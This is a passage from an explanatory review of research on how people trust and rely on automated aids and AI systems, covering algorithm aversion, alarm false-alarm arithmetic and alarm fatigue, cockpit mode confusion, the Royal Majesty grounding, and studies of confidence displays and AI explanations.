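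In a similar experiment, students saw the aid's answer before they decided. Their error rate was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right, and Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that overuse was more common than underuse. But a good aid is seldom wrong. If the same rates applied to an aid that was right 90% of the time, students would make 2.7 errors per 100 slides when it was wrong and 11.7 when it was right. That is about 14 errors in total, more than the 10 the aid would make alone, and most would come from rejecting correct answers. This calculation is rough, since the researchers estimated the error rates with signal detection methods and averaged them over aids of different quality. It still suggests that underuse can cause more errors than overuse even when people see the advice first.

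Seeing errors is one reason people reject an aid. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies with the same kind of task. Students began by thinking the aid was trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and use even when the aid did not deserve the trust, so it did not make people better at judging the aid.

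In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a similar pattern, which they called algorithm aversion. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite result in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. People made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. They gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did.

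The two results are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had watched the model make mistakes, while Logg's generally had not. Many people may also prefer a computer's judgment to a stranger's but still prefer their own to either. What people say about algorithms is also a poor guide to how they use them. Lee and See describe research in which participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to underuse the automated ones. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. So "algorithm aversion" does not describe a general attitude to computers. A hospital should expect it most among experienced staff who have just seen a system make a mistake.

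### What affects trust on average?

The most cited estimates come from *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Kristin Schaefer and colleagues. The paper sorts the influences on trust into those related to the person, such as age or personality, and those related to the automation, such as its reliability.

| Influences on trust | Average difference between groups (g) | Average correlation |
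|---|---|---|
| Related to the person | 0.49 | .16 |
| Related to the automation | 0.53 | .41 |
| All | 0.48 | .34 |

The g values measure the difference in trust between two groups in standard deviations. For example, if people with a reliable pump rate their trust at 60 out of 100 on average, people with an unreliable one rate it at 50, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20, then g is about 0.5. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the first group would trust their pump more than a randomly chosen person from the second about 64% of the time.

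People's characteristics matter nearly as much as the system's when measured by g, but much less when measured by correlation. The correlation of .16 for people's characteristics accounts for about 3% of the variation in trust, while the .41 for the system's accounts for about 17%. The two columns need not agree, because g draws on 164 comparisons from 30 studies and the other column on 63 correlations from 16 studies. Each figure also averages many different influences, so 0.53 is not the effect of making a system more reliable. All the estimates are of trust, and they don't show whether people used the system more or were right to trust it.

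Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 studies and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, including their experience with it. Two nurses could rate their trust in a pump equally low for different reasons, one because she dislikes machines and the other because she saw the pump fail yesterday. A better pump might raise the second nurse's trust but have little effect on the first's.

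Trusting people do not necessarily overuse automation. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4% of the failures of a system with constant reliability, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more research.

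Features unrelated to a system's quality also affect how much people trust it. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, found that an AI system's reliability and its human-like qualities both predicted trust. Lee and See describe pilots who were more likely to follow an aid blindly when its advice included detailed pictures, and readers who trusted a research article more when it came with a formal photograph of its author. A fluent, warm chatbot may similarly gain trust whether or not its answers are correct.

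### Do people use the systems they trust?

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that the average correlation between trust and use across people was "quite low", although researchers have often treated the two as almost interchangeable. In the experiments they reviewed that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. A designer who measured only trust would therefore overestimate how much an improvement in reliability had changed people's behaviour.

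Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether trust predicted how much 17 Army aviators used automation. The aviators did four flying-related tasks at once and could automate any of them. Questionnaires measured their general trust in technology before they started and their trust in this automation after each trial. Neither measure predicted how much they used the automation (all p > .48). They were more likely to automate target tracking and resource management than communications, and more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high.

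This is weak evidence that trust has no effect. With 17 people contributing one data point each, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The trials lasted only about five minutes, and the aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, possibly because they didn't have time to notice the difference. But the result is consistent with the larger review.

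Patton and Wickens's correlation can also be reconciled with the juice plant study, because it compares different people, while Lee and Moray followed the same people over time. A nurse may use a pump less on days when she trusts it less, and still use it more than a colleague who trusts it more but has fewer patients or more confidence in her own dosing. Trust may therefore help explain why one person's behaviour changes, but be of little use for identifying which staff will rely on a system too much.

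Recent work on AI advice has begun to measure reliance directly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a method in which people make a decision, see an AI system's prediction and then decide again. The researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare this with the trust they reported after the previous problem. They exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. A doctor who gives the same diagnosis as a chatbot in 85 cases out of 100 may not have relied on it in any of them. People overuse the AI when they switch to a wrong answer, and underuse it when they refuse to switch to a right one.

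*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may also put a lot of trust in a system because it agrees with them, without properly assessing its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, and that they may take advice despite reservations about the system. These problems are harder to detect with language models, because people often ask them for personal or moral advice that has no single correct answer. Researchers can see whether someone followed such advice, but without an error rate they can't judge whether following it was a mistake.

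### Should designers try to increase trust?

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* is more neutral, and offers its findings to designers who want to raise or lower trust. Raising trust is risky because the easiest ways to do it, such as giving the system a human-like voice, work equally well for a bad system. The doctor who ignores the diagnostic aid would benefit from trusting it more on common cases, but if a friendly voice persuaded her to trust it on every case, she would get some rare cases wrong that she now gets right.

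Lee and See recommend showing people how the system has performed in different situations and making its workings easier to understand. Displays of the system's confidence in each answer serve a similar purpose. Lee and See also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes give better results. For example, one aid might be right in 92% of cases but make errors that a doctor can't predict, so she does best to follow it every time. A second aid might be right in only 88%, but fail on every case of one type and no others. If she can recognise that type and diagnoses it correctly 70% of the time, she can take over those cases. Together, she and the second aid are then right in 88% + (0.7 × 12%), or about 96%.

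Lee has since questioned whether calibration should be the main goal. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that focusing on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable systems, and propose designing for responsivity and resilience instead. Calibration is harder to define when a system changes in response to its user, because its reliability is no longer fixed. It remains a useful standard for an aid with a measurable error rate, provided researchers apply it to what people do. A hospital would learn more from counting how often doctors follow the aid on common and rare cases than from asking them how much they trust it.

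## When do alarms help, and when do people stop heeding them?

Alarms help when they alert people to dangers they would otherwise miss, and when people can quickly tell a true alarm from a false one. People tend to stop heeding alarms that are usually false, although a study of air traffic controllers found no sign that the controllers did so when almost half their alerts were false. Designers can't simply eliminate false alarms, because an alarm sensitive enough to detect nearly every case of a rare danger will usually produce many of them.

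### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory describes how a person or device decides whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a bedside monitor combines a patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure into a risk score and sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the patient is in danger, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If the patient is safe, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

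Patients in danger have higher scores on average, but some safe patients also have high scores. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.645 − (−1.645), or 3.29.

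Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged, so reducing misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. The table shows what this monitor would do in 10,000 checks if patients were in danger in 1% of them.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 16.8% | 1 | about 1,660 | 6% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 5 | 495 | 16% |
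| High | 83% | 1% | 17 | 99 | 46% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one catches four more dangers but adds more than 1,100 false alarms. To reduce both misses and false alarms, designers have to raise d′ by using better sensors or a better way of combining their readings.

### Why most alarms for a rare danger are false

The share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of checks in which there is danger, it is

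hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

With the middle threshold and danger in 1% of checks, the share of alarms that signal real danger is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%. If the hospital moves the same monitor to a ward where danger is present in only 0.1% of checks, the share falls to 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or about 2%. The monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same as before, but a nurse now has to answer about 54 alarms to find one patient in danger.

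Even experts find this calculation hard. In 1998 Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems of this kind. The physicians solved 10% of the problems when the information came as probabilities and 46% when it came as numbers of patients.

To be useful, an alarm needs a false-alarm rate that is low compared with how often the danger occurs, however high its hit rate. On the second ward, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be true. To do this without missing more patients, the monitor would need a d′ of about 4.75. The hospital could also use the alarm only for high-risk patients, for whom danger is more common. The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts from AI agents and to any rule that requires safety alerts for rare dangers.

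An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. If a response takes two minutes, it is worthwhile on average when ignoring a real danger would do more harm than losing about 12 minutes on the first ward, or 107 on the second. Most real emergencies are far more serious than that. But a nurse may not have time to answer 54 alarms for every real one.

### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

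Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* introduced the distinction between complying with an alarm and relying on its silence. Relying too much on silence is a form of complacency. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. False alarms should then make people slower to respond to alarms, and misses should make them watch more closely when the alarm is silent.

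People follow this logic only partly. In Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), students partly adjusted to how valid a warning was but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout.

An eye-tracking experiment gave the theory some support. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), people flew a simulated drone while an aid monitored its systems. They looked less at the ground they were supposed to be searching when the aid was prone to misses, and were slower to look at the system gauges after an alert when it was prone to false alarms.

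*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) reported a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a target while watching for failures on a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of them with a failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time, and the researchers told each group which kind of error to expect. One of these aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

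| Aid | Sensitivity of the person's answers (d′) | Average response time | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms clearly harmed compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, and they judged the gauge less accurately than students with no aid. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

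False alarms also affected reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded an alarm. But even in trials where the aid stayed silent, they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they were checking the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms might be more noticeable than misses and so reduce trust in the aid as a whole, or that the many alerts were distracting.

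The harm to reliance was mainly an extra demand on students' attention. When the aid with false alarms was correctly silent, students accepted its silence 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid and 82% for the miss-prone aid. Each group had only eight students, though, and the aid with false alarms was silent in just eight of its 80 trials. Outside the experiment, it would be unusual for an alarm to sound nine times out of ten or for a danger to be present half the time.

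*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, used less extreme aids. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". Changing how often green cues were right did not change how students responded to red ones. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, students made no measurable use of the green ones, although 90% of those were right. Students found out after every trial whether they had been correct, so unnoticed misses can't explain why false alarms affected them more. Perhaps people fear missing a danger more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop relying on "no threat" cues.

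The students in all four conditions would have done better by obeying the cues than by combining them with their own judgement.

Experiments disagree about how false alarms and misses affect people's behavior. In 2009 Stephen Rice found that when people searched aerial photographs for weapons, both kinds of error made them less likely to act on alarms and less likely to rely on silence. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but did better at their other task. The most consistent finding is that false alarms weaken people's response to alarms. Whether they also make people rely less on silence seems to vary with the task and with how researchers measure reliance.

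### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

An often-quoted rule, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, is that an aid is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how the figure was reached and retested.

Wickens and Dixon found 16 studies that compared people with and without an imperfect aid. In each study, people could see the raw information and knew the aid could be wrong. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from these studies and generally scored each 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all cases it got right. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability,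 with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues dropped several studies, mostly because they lacked a suitable comparison without the aid, and added three others. They also replaced the scores with effect sizes, which measure how much an aid helped and not just whether the difference was significant. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, their line was

benefit in standard deviations = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

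This crosses zero at a reliability of 65%, close to the original figure, but the interval runs from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in benefit. For example, one aid that was right 67% of the time helped people greatly in a visual search.

The evidence that unreliable aids do harm is also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies had any results in which people did worse with the aid. Both, including the experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

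The figure also applies only where people can check for the danger themselves. If a nurse has no other way to detect a gas leak, an alarm that is right 60% of the time may be much better than nothing. Reliability is a poor measure when the danger is rare. If danger is present in 1% of checks, a broken monitor that never sounds is right 99% of the time, while the monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate is right only 95% of the time.

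Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with a system that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above the 65% cutoff if they counted all the pairs of aircraft it correctly ignored, and below the cutoff if they counted none. They also tried the share of alerts that were true, but this was not reliably related to how much an aid helped (p = .34), so they could not offer a better cutoff.

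### Ignored alarms on the job

Hospital staff hear many alarms that need no action. Barbara Drew and colleagues reported in 2014 that monitors in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, most of them inaudible. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers classified as true or false, about 89% were false. Staff can become desensitised under such conditions, a problem researchers call alarm fatigue. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video of nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had received more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This fits the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them late, but nurses with many alarms may also respond more slowly because they have more to do.

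Air traffic controllers also get many nuisance alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that in centres handling cruising traffic, 62% of alerts about converging aircraft and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. Around airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. The researchers based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they cannot show how often controllers ignored alerts they should have heeded.

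*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested whether false alerts make controllers less responsive to true ones. It examined radar records of 497 alerts about converging aircraft at five facilities, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not come too close to each other more often.

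One likely reason is that controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar and often acted before the alert sounded. They could see the problem for themselves, so they did not have to decide whether to believe the alert. The study also covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect of different false-alert rates. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, notes that research in health care has found a causal link between false alarms and cry-wolf behaviour. Nurses often can't see a patient from where they hear the alarm, which may help explain the difference.

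*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace. Experts judged 313 of them false. That left only two true alerts, too few to tell whether the false alarms had made controllers less likely to respond to real conflicts.

### What makes alarms more useful?

Graded alarms show how likely a danger is, for example with amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one, which should help a busy nurse decide which patient to see first. Studies of them have had mixed results. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues found that a four-level alarm was better than a simple on-off alarm only when the person's other task was difficult. They tested only six students, though each did thousands of trials. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage of three levels over two. Fletcher and colleagues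 reported in 2017 that a graded alarm did not make people better at picking out submarines on a simulated radar, although it changed how readily they reported one.

In theory, the case for better sensors and software is the strongest because they can reduce both misses and false alarms. Rein and colleagues report that adjustments to the aircraft-conflict system greatly increased the share of its alerts that were true. But the tests used recorded traffic, so they do not show how much better controllers would perform with the adjusted system.

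A hospital can also reduce the number of alarms by raising the threshold. In the earlier example, moving from the middle to the high threshold cuts false alarms from 495 to 99 but increases misses from 5 to 17. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some increase in false alarms may be justified, because systems that missed more conflicts appeared to hurt performance in their experiments. It is safer to remove alarms that staff never need to act on, such as a second alarm for a problem they already know about.

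Letting people check the raw data behind an alarm has better experimental support. In 2014 Manzey and colleagues reported four experiments in a simulated chemical plant, with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When people could not check the alarms, most either followed nearly all of them or ignored nearly all of them, and they ignored nearly all only when half or fewer were true. When people could check the raw data, they ignored far fewer alarms, even if checking took extra effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when the researchers gave them more to do at the same time. A hospital that displays a patient's readings beside the alarm therefore still needs enough nurses to check the readings.

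## Do feedback, confidence displays and explanations help people judge a system?

People usually judge a system better when they can see what it is doing and an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Explanations help less reliably, because they often make people accept more of a system's advice whether or not it is right. They help mainly when they make an answer easy to check.

### Losing track of the mode

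Many systems have modes, settings that change what the same input does. An infusion pump, for example, might treat 25 as millilitres per hour in one mode and as total millilitres in another. A nurse who enters 25 in the wrong mode makes a mode error. Aircraft computers are harder to follow because they also change modes by themselves, for example on reaching a chosen altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, therefore used the term mode awareness for the ability to follow what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Losing that ability is called mode confusion.

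Sarter and Woods studied pilots using a flight management computer, which can steer an aircraft along a programmed route. Twenty airline pilots flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen had flown with such a computer before, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers included tasks, failures and questions based on problems pilots had reported earlier.

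Of the 20 pilots, fewer than six had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had trouble with each of several less familiar tasks. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 forgot to disconnect the autothrottle, which controls engine power. At that speed it would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Only three pilots could name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had picked up the landing signals, and seven could name none. A pilot who had to turn away from another aircraft at that moment could waste time pressing buttons that had no effect.

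The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the descent. The display marked the loss by removing its indicators, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. This suggests that removing a symbol is a poor way to warn pilots.

The study did not compare displays, so it can't show whether a better display or better training would have solved these problems. Experience helped with some of them. Five of the six trainees entered new flight targets at least once without switching on a mode that would use them, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the problems with unfamiliar situations were too common to be explained by inexperience alone.

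Mode confusion also contributed to the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990, according to Sarter and Woods. The pilot apparently selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Within that range, the selection also put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover. Researchers are still working on ways to find such problems before they cause accidents. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapted a hazard analysis method for this purpose in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*.

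### Too much automation, or too little feedback?

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, blamed such accidents on automation that worked silently and gave people too little feedback. He thought people were wrong to blame them on too much automation.

One of Norman's examples was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The captain would have been just as removed from the controls, but the first officer would probably have mentioned that he had to correct more and more, and the crew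 could have looked for the reason while there was still time.

Another of Norman's examples weakens this comparison, because it shows that a human colleague does not always provide the feedback his thought experiment assumes. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. Norman himself used the crash to show that people can lose track of a situation without any automation.

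Crews can also miss information that is available in the cockpit. In a third case, a fuel leak made one wing lighter, and the autopilot kept the aircraft level by gradually turning the control wheel. The pilots noticed the wheel only after the flight engineer reported an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the position of the wheel, even though he had read the report of the incident.

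Norman therefore wanted automation that could detect when it was compensating more than usual and report this without becoming a nuisance. He admitted that nobody knew how to build this in general. His paper had no experiment, and his argument doesn't rule out the lumberjack effect. People may need better feedback because a system is doing more of their work.

### How the *Royal Majesty* ran aground

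On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explained what went wrong.

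Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, so the ship drifted west of its route for more than 33 hours. (Lee and See's account gives 24.)

The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite position. The letters were small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. It could have triggered a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

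The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions. The map on the main console therefore kept showing the ship on its planned route.

The autopilot had a loud alarm for bad position data, which sounded when the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. This time both positions were estimates based on the same speed and heading, so they matched even though both were wrong. Earlier GPS failures had usually set off the alarm and made the map jump about, so the officers had reason to expect an obvious sign of trouble.

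They also missed or skipped several checks.

| Check | What the crew did | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPS status | Read positions from the receiver but missed "DR" and "SOL" | The positions were only estimates |
| Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation system | Did not compare it properly with GPS | The ship's true position |
| Depth alarm | Left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 | Shallow water, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
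| First buoy in the traffic lane | Identified it by radar without seeing it | It was probably another buoy, 15 miles away |
| Second buoy | The second officer did not see it but told the captain he had | The ship was not in the lane |
| Lookouts' reports of red lights and discoloured water | The second officer took no action | Land and shoals were near |

Two officers testified that they had compared GPS with Loran-C, but the investigators concluded that nobody had done so deliberately. The captain had also ordered hourly plots on a paper chart, but the officers took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots repeated its error. In the same way, a nurse can't find a wrong dose by comparing a pump's display with the pump's own log.

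The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the equipment's design and the second officer's failure to act. It said the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". They had seen "DR" and "SOL" before and knew what they meant, so teaching them the symbols would not have helped. The investigators believed that a continuous alarm would have alerted the crew soon after they left port. This supports Norman's argument, although better feedback would not have stopped the second officer from giving the captain a false report.

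### Showing what the system is doing

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what a transparent system should show. Its three levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. The first covers the system's current and planned actions, the second the reasons for them, and the third the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. An infusion pump, for example, might show that it is raising the dose because blood pressure has fallen, and that the pressure has an 80% chance of recovering within ten minutes.

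Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested the model in 2016. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Everyone did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight. People performed better when the agent showed more of its reasoning and uncertainty. They also trusted it more, and they did not take longer or find the work harder.

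Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir found a similar pattern when they reviewed 17 experiments in 2022. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The effects varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the information into the main display. The researchers did not find the same benefits for people who only monitored a system, which is close to what the officers of the *Royal Majesty* were doing.

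These results give some support to Wickens's idea that transparency might be a "free lunch". But choosing well between two plans is different from recovering when a system fails. Also, a display can show only what the system has detected. The ship's autopilot had not detected the loss of satellite data, so a fuller account of its plans and reasons would have been just as wrong as its map.

### Showing how sure the system is

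People who know only a system's overall reliability know how far to trust it on average, but not which answers to doubt. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested whether showing people the system's confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw continually updated information about its confidence.

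Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The display gave them a reason to pay attention to contrary evidence, which the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment had often ignored.

The value of a confidence display depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. If it shows 80% confidence every time, the figure is accurate but does not help a doctor decide which answers to check. A better display might show 95% for 70 of the cases and 45% for the other 30, with the aid being right at those rates. If the doctor would be right in 70% of the 30 doubtful cases, she should follow the aid on the first 70 and her own judgement on the other 30. She would then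 get about 66.5 + 21 = 87.5 cases right on average, compared with 80 if she always followed the aid.

That gain disappears if the same cases are difficult for both the doctor and the aid. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found a similar result in 2020, when people used an AI system to predict other people's incomes. Confidence scores helped participants adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that participants may not have had enough knowledge that the system lacked.

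### Explaining the answer

An explanation gives the reasons for an answer, for example by highlighting the words or parts of an image that most influenced it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people and AI do better together than either alone. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people, getting 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right.

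Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence, which is a harder test for explanations than a comparison with just the AI's answer. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

If a study includes only correct advice, greater acceptance of that advice can look like better judgement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its experiment used only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice more often, including a misleading explanation, will make them more accurate.

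*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by including a deliberately biased model. The study randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases without AI to establish a baseline, then three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. One bias was to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were chest X-ray images highlighting the areas the model had relied on.

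| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have had no effect or prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would still be less accurate than they were without AI.

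Whether a hospital would gain from such a model depends on the share of its patients the bias affects. If that share is b, the model without explanations breaks even when 2.9(1 − b) = 11.3b, or at about 20%. With explanations, it breaks even at about 33%. These estimates are rough because the effect of the explanations was so uncertain, but they show that a model that helps most patients can be harmful on a ward where the affected group is large.

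A smaller study also found that explanations added little to the benefit of the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation, but the last increase was not significant. The surgeons went through these conditions in sequence, so part of the improvement could have come from looking at the scans again.

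In another study in the review, 118 non-experts rated explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. They found these easier to understand and more satisfying than two other kinds of explanation, and trusted them more. But people can be satisfied with an explanation and still fail to notice that the answer is wrong.

### When is an explanation worth reading?

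In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that these results were disappointing because explanations help people make better decisions only if they let people verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because following the line is much easier than solving the maze. But a doctor shown a highlighted patch on an X-ray still has to read the X-ray to know whether the patch indicates pneumonia.

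A simple model shows how easy the check has to be. Suppose a share e of a system's answers are wrong, accepting a wrong answer costs L minutes, checking an answer takes v minutes and doing the task again takes r minutes. If checking finds every mistake and a person who redoes the task always gets it right, the average costs are:

- accept every answer: eL
- check every answer and redo the wrong ones: v + er
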